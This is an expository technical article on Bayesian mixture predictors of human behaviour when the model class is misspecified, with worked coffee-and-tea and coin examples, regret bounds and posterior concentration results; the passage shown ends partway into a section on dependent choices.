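# Bayesian mixture prediction of human behavior when no model in the class is right

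## Predicting a person with a mixture of models

Bayesian mixture prediction combines many probability models instead of choosing one. The predictor gives each model a weight and forecasts with the weighted average. After every outcome, it raises the weights of the models that had given that outcome a high probability and lowers the weights of the others. When the outcomes are a person's choices, the average is a forecast of what that person will do next. A machine that samples a choice from this forecast and carries it out is called an imitator, and the person it copies is called the demonstrator.

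The method has a strong guarantee if one of the models is exactly right, but a collection small enough to compute with almost never contains an exactly right model of a person.

### The parts, and one update by hand

Here, a model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next choice, given everything recorded so far. The model class is the set of models to which the predictor gives any weight. Each model starts with a positive prior weight that reflects how plausible it seemed before any data arrived, and these weights sum to one. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the choices the demonstrator actually made. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the model's likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The rescaled weights are the posterior, and the mixture predictor uses them to average the models' forecasts of the next choice.

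Suppose the demonstrator drinks either coffee or tea each morning, and the class contains a coffee model, which gives coffee a probability of 0.9 every day, and a coin model, which gives it 0.5. With prior weights of 0.8 on the coffee model and 0.2 on the coin model, the mixture gives coffee a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The demonstrator then drinks tea.

| | Coffee model | Coin model |
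|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability given to tea | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Product of the two | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Posterior weight (product ÷ 0.18) | 0.44 | 0.56 |

One cup of tea puts the coin model ahead, with a weight of 0.56, so the forecast of coffee for the second morning is 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.5, or about 0.68.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to what happened, so a higher loss means a worse forecast. On the first morning, the mixture assigned tea a probability of 0.18, and its loss was 1.71. The coffee model's loss was 2.30 and the coin model's was 0.69. If a forecast assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs, its loss is infinite.

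Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with a model instead of the true process. It is never negative, since no forecast beats the true probabilities on average. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin each morning, the mixture's first forecast has a KL divergence of 0.26, and its second, made after seeing the demonstrator choose tea, has a KL divergence of 0.07. If the first toss had led to coffee, the KL divergence of the second forecast would have risen to 0.34. Chance outcomes can temporarily shift weight toward worse models, which is why the guarantee below concerns expected values.

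### The guarantee when one model is right

A prediction problem is realizable when the model class contains the true process. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a bound for this case that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1970s. If the true process has prior weight w, the expected KL divergence of the mixture's forecasts, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w).

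The proof is short. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of choices is a sum with one term per model: the model's prior weight times the probability that the model gives the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true process's own term:

mixture(sequence) ≥ w × truth(sequence)

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true process's by at most ln(1/w) on every sequence. Averaged over sequences, this excess is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole histories, which the chain rule splits into a sum of the expected KL divergences of the single forecasts. The bound stays the same however many choices the mixture predicts.

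The forecasts must converge because the sum has infinitely many terms, none of them negative, and a finite total. If the forecasts stayed wrong by some fixed amount, or kept returning to an error of that size forever, the total would grow without bound. In the coffee example, with a fair coin as the truth, the upper bound is ln 5, about 1.61, and the first morning accounts for 0.26 of it.

Hutter also uses the bound to show that the expected number of occasions on which the mixture's probability for a given choice is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε², where w is the prior weight of the true model. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 690 occasions when w is one in a thousand and about 1,380 when w is one in a million. Making the prior weight a thousand times smaller only doubles the limit here, so a predictor can use a very large class of models.

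Even with this guarantee, as *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes, one cannot in general determine when the errors occur, and some may come late. The mixture's probabilities also converge to the true ones in difference, but not necessarily in ratio. In a two-model example of Hutter's, the true probability of one outcome shrinks like 1/t³ over time, while the wrong model's shrinks like 1/t². On a history where that outcome never occurs, the mixture overestimates its probability by a factor that grows without limit, though both the mixture's probability and the true one approach zero.

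The bound applies to the exact mixture, but a trained neural network only approximates one. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how the approximation affects the bound. Suppose a network's expected total log loss, over sequences drawn from the prior, exceeds the exact mixture's by δ bits. For a particular true process with prior weight w, the bound on total KL divergence is then about 1.6 × (log₂(1/w) + δ/w), and they prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. If w is one in a million and δ is a hundredth of a bit, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. Averaged over the prior, the extra squared error is only of order δ. A network can therefore predict typical people well but an unusual person badly, even if the exact mixture would quickly learn to predict that person.

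### Why a usable class leaves things out

Everything so far assumes that the class contains the true distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers which class makes that assumption least restrictive. Solomonoff's class includes every distribution that a computer program can generate, and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. The bound then holds as long as human choices follow some computable distribution, however complex.

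No computer can run this predictor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives two reasons: the prior weights depend on the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can find in general, and the average covers infinitely many programs. A predictor that a computer can run has to use a smaller class of models.

One way to predict a person with a mixture of models is to limit the models' memory. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that began in data compression, predicts a binary sequence with models that look back at most D steps. Each model is a tree of questions about the recent past, with a probability at the end of each branch. There are 26 tree shapes when D is 3 and 458,330 when D is 5, and *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) calls this "a huge class". The algorithm can still average over all the trees efficiently because they share so many branches.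 *Context Tree Switching* (2011) gives the running time as proportional to n × D for n observations. Limiting memory makes this shortcut possible, but it also means that no model in the class can distinguish two histories that agree in their last D entries.

Designers can also limit running time. Li and Teng describe training neural networks on data from randomly chosen programs, with caps on the programs' length and runtime. In most applied work, the designer fixes the features in advance, so every model in the class is a function of the same few columns in a database.

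### How a person falls outside

A person can carry the effects of an experience for decades. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009) compared households' willingness to take financial risks with the stock-market returns they had lived through, controlling for age, year and a broad set of household characteristics. Recent returns mattered most, but returns early in life still had a significant influence several decades later. This pattern can explain why few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after a bad decade for the market, and why many did in the late 1990s. If every model in the class uses only the last five years of a person's history, none can distinguish two investors whose last five years were identical but whose childhoods differed.

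Judges who set bail learn facts that are missing from the data. *Man and machine* (2026), an analysis of algorithms in judicial decisions, calls these facts "unobservables" and gives a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter, using more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated every small decision tree that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one, then looked for cases that all of those trees got wrong. These cases made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or some detail of the case that the data left out.

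A person who acts on hidden information can still be inside the class. If remorse varies at random from one case to the next, a model can treat it as noise and give the right probability of release given the recorded facts. The person falls outside the class when the hidden fact persists or follows a pattern, so that one decision carries information about the next that no model in the class can use.

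Strong chess players calculate, and a network that maps a position straight to a move has limited room to do the same. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts from Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human chess moves. It leaves Maia-3 unchanged and adds a small network that adjusts the forecasts using a chess engine's evaluations. For very strong players, rated 2500 to 2800, this cut log loss by less than 1%. For players rated above 3000, it cut log loss by 22%, or 18% in the fast games that Maia-3 was trained on.

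That top group has only 105 players, and part of the gain could have come from extra training data. So Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. Above 3000, the version with evaluations did 9.6% better than the one without, which improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. The benefit was largest where Maia-3's top predicted move failed to a tactic and the human had avoided that move. The human's move was nearly always among Maia-3's top sixteen candidates, so Maia-3 lacked the calculation needed to choose among them. In Go, the evaluations gave a similar but smaller gain for professionals and none for amateurs.

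### A worked case: Alice and the deadline

A class can also fail because it is built on a wrong theory of how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The learner infers R from whether she works or waits each day.

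In the first class of models, Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. Without the noise, she would write the paper on day one if she valued it, since delay only makes her worse off, and would never write it otherwise. The second class also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a well-documented tendency to give too much weight to immediate drawbacks, which causes procrastination.

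Alice waits until the last day to do the work. After six days of waiting, nearly all the posterior weight in the first class is on models in which she does not care about the paper, so a forecast from that class would favor another day of waiting. When she works on day nine, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because only models in which Alice acts very randomly still fit the whole record. Nine days of observation have taught the learner almost nothing about R. In the second class, the posterior probability that she doesn't care never becomes high.

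The noise setting lets the first class assign nonzero probability to every possible record, so the learner never observes an outcome that its models rule out. Instead, it attributes a pattern that had a cause to chance.

### Misspecification and ignorance

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a class of models is correctly specified if some member of it generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) places misspecification between two extremes that theorists have studied for longer. In the realizable setting, the truth is in the class. The individual-sequence setting makes no assumptions about the data, and a guarantee still holds there, but relative to the best model in the class instead of the truth.

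Even when one of its models is true, a predictor may not know which one, but it can learn this from data. Its total extra log loss from not knowing is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the true model, so the average extra loss per choice falls toward zero as the number of choices grows. With a prior weight of one in a thousand, that average is below 0.007 after a thousand choices. Jewson notes that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot relieve the effect of a wrong model.

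Suppose the demonstrator in the coffee example strictly alternates between tea and coffee. Neither of the two models is right, but the coin model is closer, and its posterior probability reaches about 98% after ten mornings and 99.99% after twenty. From then on, the mixture gives coffee a probability of about one half every day. Its log loss stays at about 0.69 per day even after thirty years, although a person could learn the pattern within a week.

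Now suppose the demonstrator really does toss a coin. The final posterior, the forecasts and the loss of 0.69 per morning are the same as for the alternating demonstrator. But here the KL divergence is zero and nobody could do better, whereas the alternating demonstrator's entire loss is avoidable. Neither the posterior nor the average loss distinguishes the two cases. A weight of 99.99% on one model means only that it predicted better than the other models in the class.

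Changing the model class improves predictions of the alternating demonstrator. If we move one hundredth of the prior weight from the coffee model to a third model, which predicts the opposite of yesterday's drink with probability 0.95, the new model leads after five alternations. The same holds for the real cases. Another ten thousand bail hearings would not add a gang tattoo to the court's database, and extra games did little to improve predictions of the strongest chess players until the engine's evaluations were added.

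There is no reason to expect such additions to end for people in general. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined the three standard models of how preferences lead to actions: perfect optimization, and two versions in which choices are partly random. All three differ observably from human data. They think a behavioral model completely free of misspecification will never be realistic, except possibly in narrow domains. They don't prove this, but the chess results support it. Chess is a very narrow domain, with full information and millions of recorded decisions, yet the best available model of human players still left out something that mattered.

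## What the mixture guarantees when every model is wrong

The proof of the ln(1/w) bound uses only one fact about the true process: it is one of the terms in the sum that makes up the mixture. Every other model in the class is a term in that sum too, so the same inequality holds for any of them:

mixture(sequence) ≥ w × model(sequence)

Here w is the prior weight of whichever model we pick, however wrong it is. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the model's by at most ln(1/w) on every sequence of choices. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, warns that this takes some getting used to, because the constant does not depend on what produced the data.

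Suppose the class contains a million models with equal prior weights. Then ln(1/w) is 13.8 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The mixture's regret, which is its total loss minus the best model's total loss, is therefore at most 13.8 nats, however long the record is. After a thousand choices, that is at most 0.014 nats per choice. The inequality holds for all the models at once, so nobody needs to know beforehand which one will turn out best.

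Rearranging Bayes' rule also shows that the mixture's extra loss relative to a model is exactly ln(posterior weight ÷ prior weight). In the earlier example of the demonstrator who alternates between tea and coffee, the coin model's weight rises from 0.2 to almost 1, so the mixture's extra loss rises to almost ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, and stays there. Over thirty years, the coin model loses about 7,595 nats and the mixture loses about 1.6 more.

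### What the bound leaves out

All 7,595 of those nats were avoidable. The bound limits how far the mixture falls behind the best model in its class, but not how far either falls behind a forecaster who understands the person.

No predictor can guarantee such a limit without assuming something about the person. A contrary demonstrator could read the forecast each morning and pick whichever of the two drinks has the lower probability. That probability is never above one half, so the predictor loses at least 0.69 nats every morning and would do no worse by always giving each drink a probability of one half. Ryabko uses this argument to show that for every predictor there is a sequence it cannot predict.

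The bound also covers a total, not any single forecast. With a million equally weighted models, nearly all of the 13.8 nats can come from one choice that the best model predicted with near certainty and the mixture gave about one chance in a million. That choice can come late in the record, so the average loss can be small even when the mixture makes a rare but serious error.

The forecasts also need not converge when every model is wrong, although they do in the realizable case. The mixture can fall behind a model on some days and catch up on others, forever. Suppose one model gives coffee a probability of 0.8 every day and another gives it 0.2, with equal prior weights, and the demonstrator alternates between coffee and tea, starting with coffee. On coffee days the mixture gives coffee 0.5, and its log loss is 0.47 nats higher than the first model's. On tea days it gives tea 0.32, against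 that model's 0.2, and its loss is 0.47 nats lower. The regret relative to the first model returns to zero every second day, while the mixture's probability for coffee keeps alternating between 0.5 and 0.68.

The guarantee covers only log loss, and a forecast with a low log loss can still lead to bad choices by another measure. In a regression experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), the mixture's log loss was as good as the theory guarantees, but its average squared error for the first hundred observations was about three times that of the best model.

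### Barron's bound, for models with adjustable parameters

Many models have parameters that can take any value in a range, such as the probability of coffee. A smooth prior over that range gives each single value zero weight, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

A 1998 result by the statistician Andrew Barron covers this case, in expectation instead of on every sequence. Grünwald and van Ommen state it for observations that come independently from one unknown distribution. It uses the closest model, meaning the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true process to it:

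expected total loss of the mixture − expected total loss of the closest model ≤ redundancy

Barron concentrated on the realizable case, but the proof also holds when every model in the class is wrong. The redundancy depends on the prior and grows slowly with the number of observations, n. For many standard families of models it is about (k/2) ln n plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the closest distribution.

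With n observations, the data can separate two values of a parameter only if they differ by more than roughly 1/√n. All values within that distance of the best one predict about equally well, so their prior weights count together. For each parameter, their share of the prior is proportional to 1/√n. With k parameters the share is proportional to n to the power −k/2, and ln(1/share) gives the formula's (k/2) ln n. In the regression experiment k was 6, so the formula gives 13.8 nats after 100 observations, the same as for a million equally weighted models, and 27.6 nats after 10,000.

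Barron compares the mixture with the model closest to the true process, whereas regret compares it with the model that turns out to predict the record best. The true process determines the closest model before any data arrive, but chance may favor a different model on a particular record. The mixture can beat the closest model, which makes the left side of Barron's inequality negative, but it can never beat the best model in hindsight, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

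Vituri and Feder show that, under certain regularity conditions, the lowest worst-case regret any predictor can achieve is about the same whether the truth lies inside or outside the class. That regret depends mainly on the class, and much less on the wider range of processes that might have produced the data. An ordinary mixture over the class does not always achieve it. Feder (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, studied the class of bell curves with a known spread and an unknown center. For this class, the lowest worst-case regrets with the truth inside and outside the class coincide in the long run, but the traditional Bayesian estimators do not achieve that regret. The predictor needs extra protection against data with more extreme values than a bell curve would typically produce.

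### Classes too large to list

The ln(1/w) bound holds for every countable class, meaning one whose models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. If model number k gets a prior weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights sum to one, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds the thousandth model's by at most about 13.8 nats. For every model in the class, the bound on the average extra loss per choice goes to zero as the number of choices grows.

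A mixture can also achieve vanishing average regret against every process in some uncountable classes. One example is the class of finite-memory processes, in which the next outcome depends only on some fixed number of recent outcomes. There are uncountably many of these because their probabilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010) shows that a mixture over only the finite-memory processes with rational probabilities, which are countable, achieves vanishing average regret against all of them. This works because every finite-memory process can be approximated by processes in the countable set that predict almost as well on every sequence, so a mixture that predicts nearly as well as the approximations also predicts nearly as well as the original process.

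Stationary processes are a larger class. Their statistics do not change over time, but their memory can reach back without limit. Ryabko proved that no predictor, Bayesian or not, has vanishing average regret against all of them. For every endless sequence of coffees and teas, there is a stationary process that depends on a hidden counter. At each step, the counter goes up by one with probability 2/3 and falls back to zero with probability 1/3. At zero the process produces a special third symbol, and at any other count it produces the entry at that place in the sequence. If the data are exactly that sequence, the process gives each next entry a probability of about 2/3, which is a loss of 0.41 nats per choice.

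So for every sequence of coffees and teas, some stationary process loses only about 0.41 nats per choice. A predictor with vanishing average regret would have to match that loss on all of these sequences. No predictor can, because every predictor loses at least 0.69 nats per choice against the contrary demonstrator.

When the data come from a stationary process, a mixture of finite-memory predictors dating from 1988 predicts them with an average error that goes to zero, whichever stationary process it is. So there may be a predictor that can learn every process in a class even when no predictor can compete with all the members of that class on arbitrary data.

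### A class that no mixture can use

When the class contains all stationary processes, no predictor can guarantee low regret on every source of data. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) gives a different class for which some predictor's average regret always goes to zero, but no Bayesian mixture can match it. For every mixture over that class, there is a source of data on which the mixture's regret grows in proportion to the number of choices.

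The construction uses three symbols, which can stand for coffee, tea and juice. A demonstrator drinks tea on a third of mornings and coffee on the rest, in no particular order, and never drinks juice. The class has one model for each infinite sequence of coffees and teas in those proportions, called the model's script. As long as the record matches its script, a model gives tea probability 1/3 and coffee 2/3, whatever the script's next entry is. After the first mismatch, the model always predicts juice with certainty.

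The model whose script matches the demonstrator's whole record never predicts juice, and it loses 0.64 nats per morning on average. That script isn't known in advance, so suppose the mixture's prior spreads over the scripts as if a biased coin had written them. After a morning when the demonstrator chooses coffee, the scripts that listed tea for that morning have failed. Their models hold a third of the weight and now predict juice. The next morning rules those models out, but by then another share of the scripts has failed.

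| Forecast for the next morning | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the matching script | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mixture, after a coffee morning | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Mixture, after a tea morning | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The mixture keeps giving juice these probabilities forever. It loses 1.27 nats per morning, twice as much as the model with the matching script and more than the 1.10 nats it would lose by giving all three drinks equal probability every day. Ryabko proved that no other prior over the class does better on average across these sequences. Yet a biased coin that gives tea probability 1/3 every morning does as well as the model with the matching script, though it has no script. The coin is not in the class, and no weighted average of the models in the class reproduces it. Ryabko's successful predictor averages this coin with a model that gives the three drinks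 equal probability and a countable set of models for records that are all juice from some morning on.

This is consistent with the ln(1/w) bound. There are uncountably many scripts, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. For the rest, ln(1/w) is infinite. Finite-memory processes avoid the problem because they have neighbors on a countable list, but a script has no useful neighbors, because two scripts that differ on a single morning lead to completely different forecasts from then on.

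Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the models would fail too, including "expert advice" methods, which weight each forecaster by its past losses. Each model already gives the demonstrator's record so little probability that any further penalty for uncertainty about the script is too much. The class is artificial, and nobody would build it to predict a person, but it shows that a good model in the class does not guarantee a good mixture when the class is uncountable.

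### Minimize regret, or enlarge the class

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) describes a statistician who can model some aspects of a process but doesn't understand others. The statistician can keep the models and minimize regret against them, or enlarge the class until it plausibly contains the truth and treat the aspects that aren't understood as arbitrary.

Minimizing regret requires no belief about the person. With a finite class, the designer knows the bound on regret before the first observation. But low regret is of little use if all the models are poor. For uncountable classes, there is also no general test of whether a combination of the models can achieve low regret, though people have proved that it can for particular families.

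Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, recommends enlarging the class and supports this with a theorem about the realizable case, where the class contains the truth. For any class, however large, and any rival predictor, there is a mixture over countably many members of the class that predicts nearly as well as the rival, whichever member is the truth. Over n choices, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 8 ln n nats plus a smaller term. For a thousand choices, 8 ln n is about 55 nats. Predictors other than mixtures can therefore offer little improvement when the class contains the truth.

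The enlarged class may contain processes that no predictor can fully learn. One of Ryabko's examples is a process with stable statistics that change abruptly at arbitrary moments, like a person who keeps a habit for months and then drops it. A predictor can learn each habit but cannot foresee the next change, so its average error never reaches zero. Ryabko accepts this error because a mixture can still be the best predictor available.

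The difficulty is building the class. Ryabko concedes that enlarging it may make modeling harder, and the theorem proves that a good prior exists without giving a practical way to find it. For human behavior, nobody can even check that the class contains the true process. Ryabko also considers a weaker assumption, that some model in the class has an average error that goes to zero. If any predictor achieves this for every process that meets the assumption, some mixture does too. Even this assumption is demanding for models of people, because a model that never has access to what a judge observes in the courtroom may keep making the same error.

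The two responses are compatible for any class that a computer can store, because such a class is countable and one mixture over it has both guarantees. Going from a million equally weighted models to a billion raises the bound on the mixture's excess log loss over the best model in the class from 13.8 to 20.7 nats. This bound holds whether or not the class contains the truth. If the truth is among the added models, 20.7 nats also limits the mixture's total expected KL divergence from the truth.

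The penalty for enlarging the class, ln(1/w), becomes large when the number of models grows exponentially with the length of the record. A class with one model for every possible ten-year record of coffee and tea would contain a model of the demonstrator's record. But with equal weights, ln(1/w) would be about 2,530 nats, exactly the loss from ten years of coin-toss forecasts.

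## The model on which the posterior settles

If each choice is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the posterior weight ends up on the model closest to that distribution in KL divergence. The bound on regret is not enough to determine which model gets the weight.

### Why the closest model wins

Suppose the class is finite and model A is closer to the truth than every other member. Let B be any of the others. After n choices, Bayes' rule gives:

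ln(weight of A ÷ weight of B) = ln(prior weight of A ÷ prior weight of B) + sum of n terms, each ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability)

The left side is the log posterior odds for A against B. Each choice adds one term to the sum, equal to B's log loss on that choice minus A's. The choices are independent draws from one distribution, so the terms are too, and their mean is B's expected log loss minus A's. The true process's expected log loss cancels when we subtract one KL divergence from the other, so this mean is also:

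KL divergence to B − KL divergence to A

This mean is positive because A is closer. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms converges to it. The log odds for A therefore grow by that amount per choice in the long run, and the odds grow exponentially. The same holds against each of the finitely many other models, so A's posterior weight goes to one.

The prior adds only a constant to the log odds. If A starts with a millionth of B's weight, its log odds relative to B start at −13.8. If they grow by 0.277 nats per choice, A's weight reaches B's after about 50 choices.

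"Closest" here means closest in log loss, and that model can be one most people would call worse. Suppose a demonstrator picks the same option 999 times in 1,000. A model that predicts this option with certainty is nearly always right, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to a choice the demonstrator sometimes makes. A fair coin has a KL divergence of 0.685. If the class contains only these two models, all the weight moves to the fair coin the first time the demonstrator picks the other option.

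### Two coins, neither of them right

Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate the theory with a class of two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and they have equal prior weights. Heads and tails can stand for any two options open to a demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.6 each time, independently of earlier choices. The KL divergences are:

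- to the 0.8 coin: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105
- to the 0.2 coin: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.382

The log odds for the 0.8 coin therefore grow by 0.277 nats per toss on average. Each heads multiplies the odds by four and each tails divides them by four, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. After 100 tosses, heads typically lead tails by about 20, and the odds are about a trillion to one.

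A weighted average of the two coins gives the right probability, though neither coin does on its own: 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. The mixture's weights come close to these values early on and then move away from them.

| Heads minus tails | Weight on the 0.8 coin | Forecast of heads | KL divergence of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.165 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
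| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.102 |

The forecast's KL divergence is 0.020 before the first toss and 0.105 in the long run, about five times as much. If the designer had started with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the first forecast would have been perfect, but the first toss would have made the next one worse, raising it to 0.73 after heads or lowering it to 0.40 after tails.

This happens because the mixture describes a process in which someone picks one coin at the start and tosses it every time. Each coin's posterior weight is the probability that it produced the whole record. A process that picks a coin afresh before each toss would give heads a probability of 0.6 forever. That process is in the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the models, but not in the class itself. Over a thousand tosses, the mixture's loss is about 105 nats higher than this average's,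 though it never exceeds the better coin's loss by more than 0.7 nats.

Adding every coin between 0.2 and 0.8 solves the problem here, since the class then contains the 0.6 coin. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that adding the models in between is not enough in general. The class must contain all averages of its members for the posterior to concentrate as fast as it would with a correct model. In ordinary regression, that means allowing mixtures of arbitrarily many bell curves, which they consider impractical.

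Misspecification also makes an early mistake more likely. After 50 tosses with a true probability of 0.6, the 0.2 coin is ahead in about 6% of records. If the true probability were 0.8, it would be ahead in about one in two million.

### Confidence in one of two equally bad models

Now suppose the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.5. Both coins have a KL divergence of 0.223, so the log odds follow a random walk without drift. Each toss moves them up or down by 1.386 nats with equal probability.

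A random walk spreads out over time, so the posterior concentrates on one coin anyway. After 10 tosses, the chance that one coin has more than 99% of the weight is 34%. After 100 tosses it is 76%, and after 10,000 it is 98%. By then, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which corresponds to odds of about 10⁶⁰ to one.

The walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the favored coin keeps changing, but the average wait for a return is infinite. In about half of all records of 10,000 tosses, the same coin leads throughout the last 5,000. The mixture starts with the correct forecast of 0.5, but for most of those 5,000 tosses it forecasts heads with a probability close to 0.8 or 0.2.

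The problem persists when one coin is slightly closer to the truth. If the true probability is 0.505, the 0.8 coin is the closest model and the log odds eventually favor it. But after 10,000 tosses the 0.2 coin is still ahead in about 16% of records, usually by enormous odds. Those odds correctly measure how much better one coin fitted the record, but they greatly overstate the evidence about which coin will better predict future tosses.

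### Larger classes

The proof for finite classes does not carry over directly to infinite ones. The law of large numbers applies to each model separately, but some models' averages take much longer to settle than others. In an infinite class, there may always be some bad model that has fitted well so far. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives the extreme example of a model that endlessly repeats the record up to today. This model gives today's record a probability of one and usually fails soon afterward. By then, another model that repeats the longer record fits perfectly. If the prior gives such models too much weight, they can dominate the posterior at every stage.

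Theorems for infinite classes therefore need conditions that limit these lucky fits. Robert Berk proved the classic result in 1966, that the posterior concentrates on the parameters in the prior's support that minimize the KL divergence (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Shalizi describes Berk's conditions as independent draws from one distribution, together with rather strong restrictions on the likelihood functions and the parameter space. *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) gives a version for compact parameter spaces, such as an interval that includes its endpoints. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk found that exponential models, a family that includes coins and bell curves, behave well under mild conditions.

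Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, cover classes too rich for a fixed number of parameters to describe. They still assume independent draws from one distribution. A closest model must exist at a finite KL divergence, and the ratio of any other model's probability to the closest model's must have a finite average under the truth. Their main theorem then needs two further conditions:

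- **Prior mass.** The prior gives enough weight to models that predict almost as well as the closest one. Their extra log loss must be small on average, and so must its square.
- **Limited complexity.** A limited number of groups covers all the models farther away, and the data can distinguish each group from the closest model. Each group must be convex, meaning that it includes all averages of its members.

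The posterior weight beyond any fixed distance from the closest model goes to zero if the prior weight is positive at every level of closeness and the number of groups at every distance is finite. Stronger versions of these conditions also determine how fast this happens.

The groups must be convex because models that predict poorly on their own can predict well when averaged, just as the average of the two coins can match the truth when neither coin does. If some average of distant models predicts better than the closest model, the distant models may keep their weight as a group even though each one predicts worse. Prior weight near the closest model is not enough to prevent this. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples, and such failures can also occur in realistic problems.

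A wrong model can still get part of the answer right. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under their conditions, a regression predictor that wrongly assumes errors follow a bell curve still learns the correct average outcome for each input. Similarly, the mixture could learn how much a demonstrator spends on average in each situation and still misjudge the chance of an unusually large purchase.

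When several models tie for closest to the truth, the theorems imply only that the posterior weight ends up near the set of tied models. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the models are bell curves centered at −1 or below, or at 1 or above, and the true curve is centered at 0, so the curves at −1 and 1 tie. They call the example somewhat artificial and did not know of a more interesting one in the rich classes they study. Near-ties seem more plausible between two simple theories of a person, and over a short record a near-tie behaves much like an exact one.

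### What the width of the posterior measures

If the models have adjustable parameters, the posterior is a distribution over parameter values. In the realizable case, it approaches a bell curve after many observations (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The curve is centered on the best-fitting value, and its width matches how much that value would vary between fresh records of the same length. A 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior, therefore contains the true value in about 95% of records.

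*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to classes that do not contain the truth. For independent data, the extension assumes that a single parameter value is closest to the truth and that log probabilities vary smoothly around it. The expected log loss must curve upward in every direction from that value, and the prior density must be continuous and positive there. The posterior must also shrink toward that value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

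Under these conditions, the posterior still approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting value, and it still narrows around the closest model. But the width is generally wrong. For one parameter, let V be the curvature of the expected log loss at the closest value, and let J be the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log loss at that value. Then:

- variance of the posterior ≈ 1/(nV)
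- variance of the best-fitting value between records ≈ J/(nV²)

If the model is right, J equals V and the two variances agree. If it is wrong, they usually differ, because the posterior variance depends only on the curvature, while the real variation also depends on how much the slope fluctuates.

Their example is a class of bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown center. If the data's standard deviation is really 2, the 95% credible interval contains the true center in only 67% of records, and if it is 10, in only 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval is too wide and contains the center in more than 99.9% of records. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models whose log-likelihood is a concave function of the parameter.

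Correcting the width would not reveal how wrong the class is, since even an accurate interval shrinks to nothing as data accumulate.

### Choices that depend on earlier choices

So far, every choice has been an independent draw, but people have habits and streaks. Suppose a demonstrator repeats the previous choice with probability 0.92 after heads and 0.88 after tails. In the long run, 60% of the choices are heads, as before.

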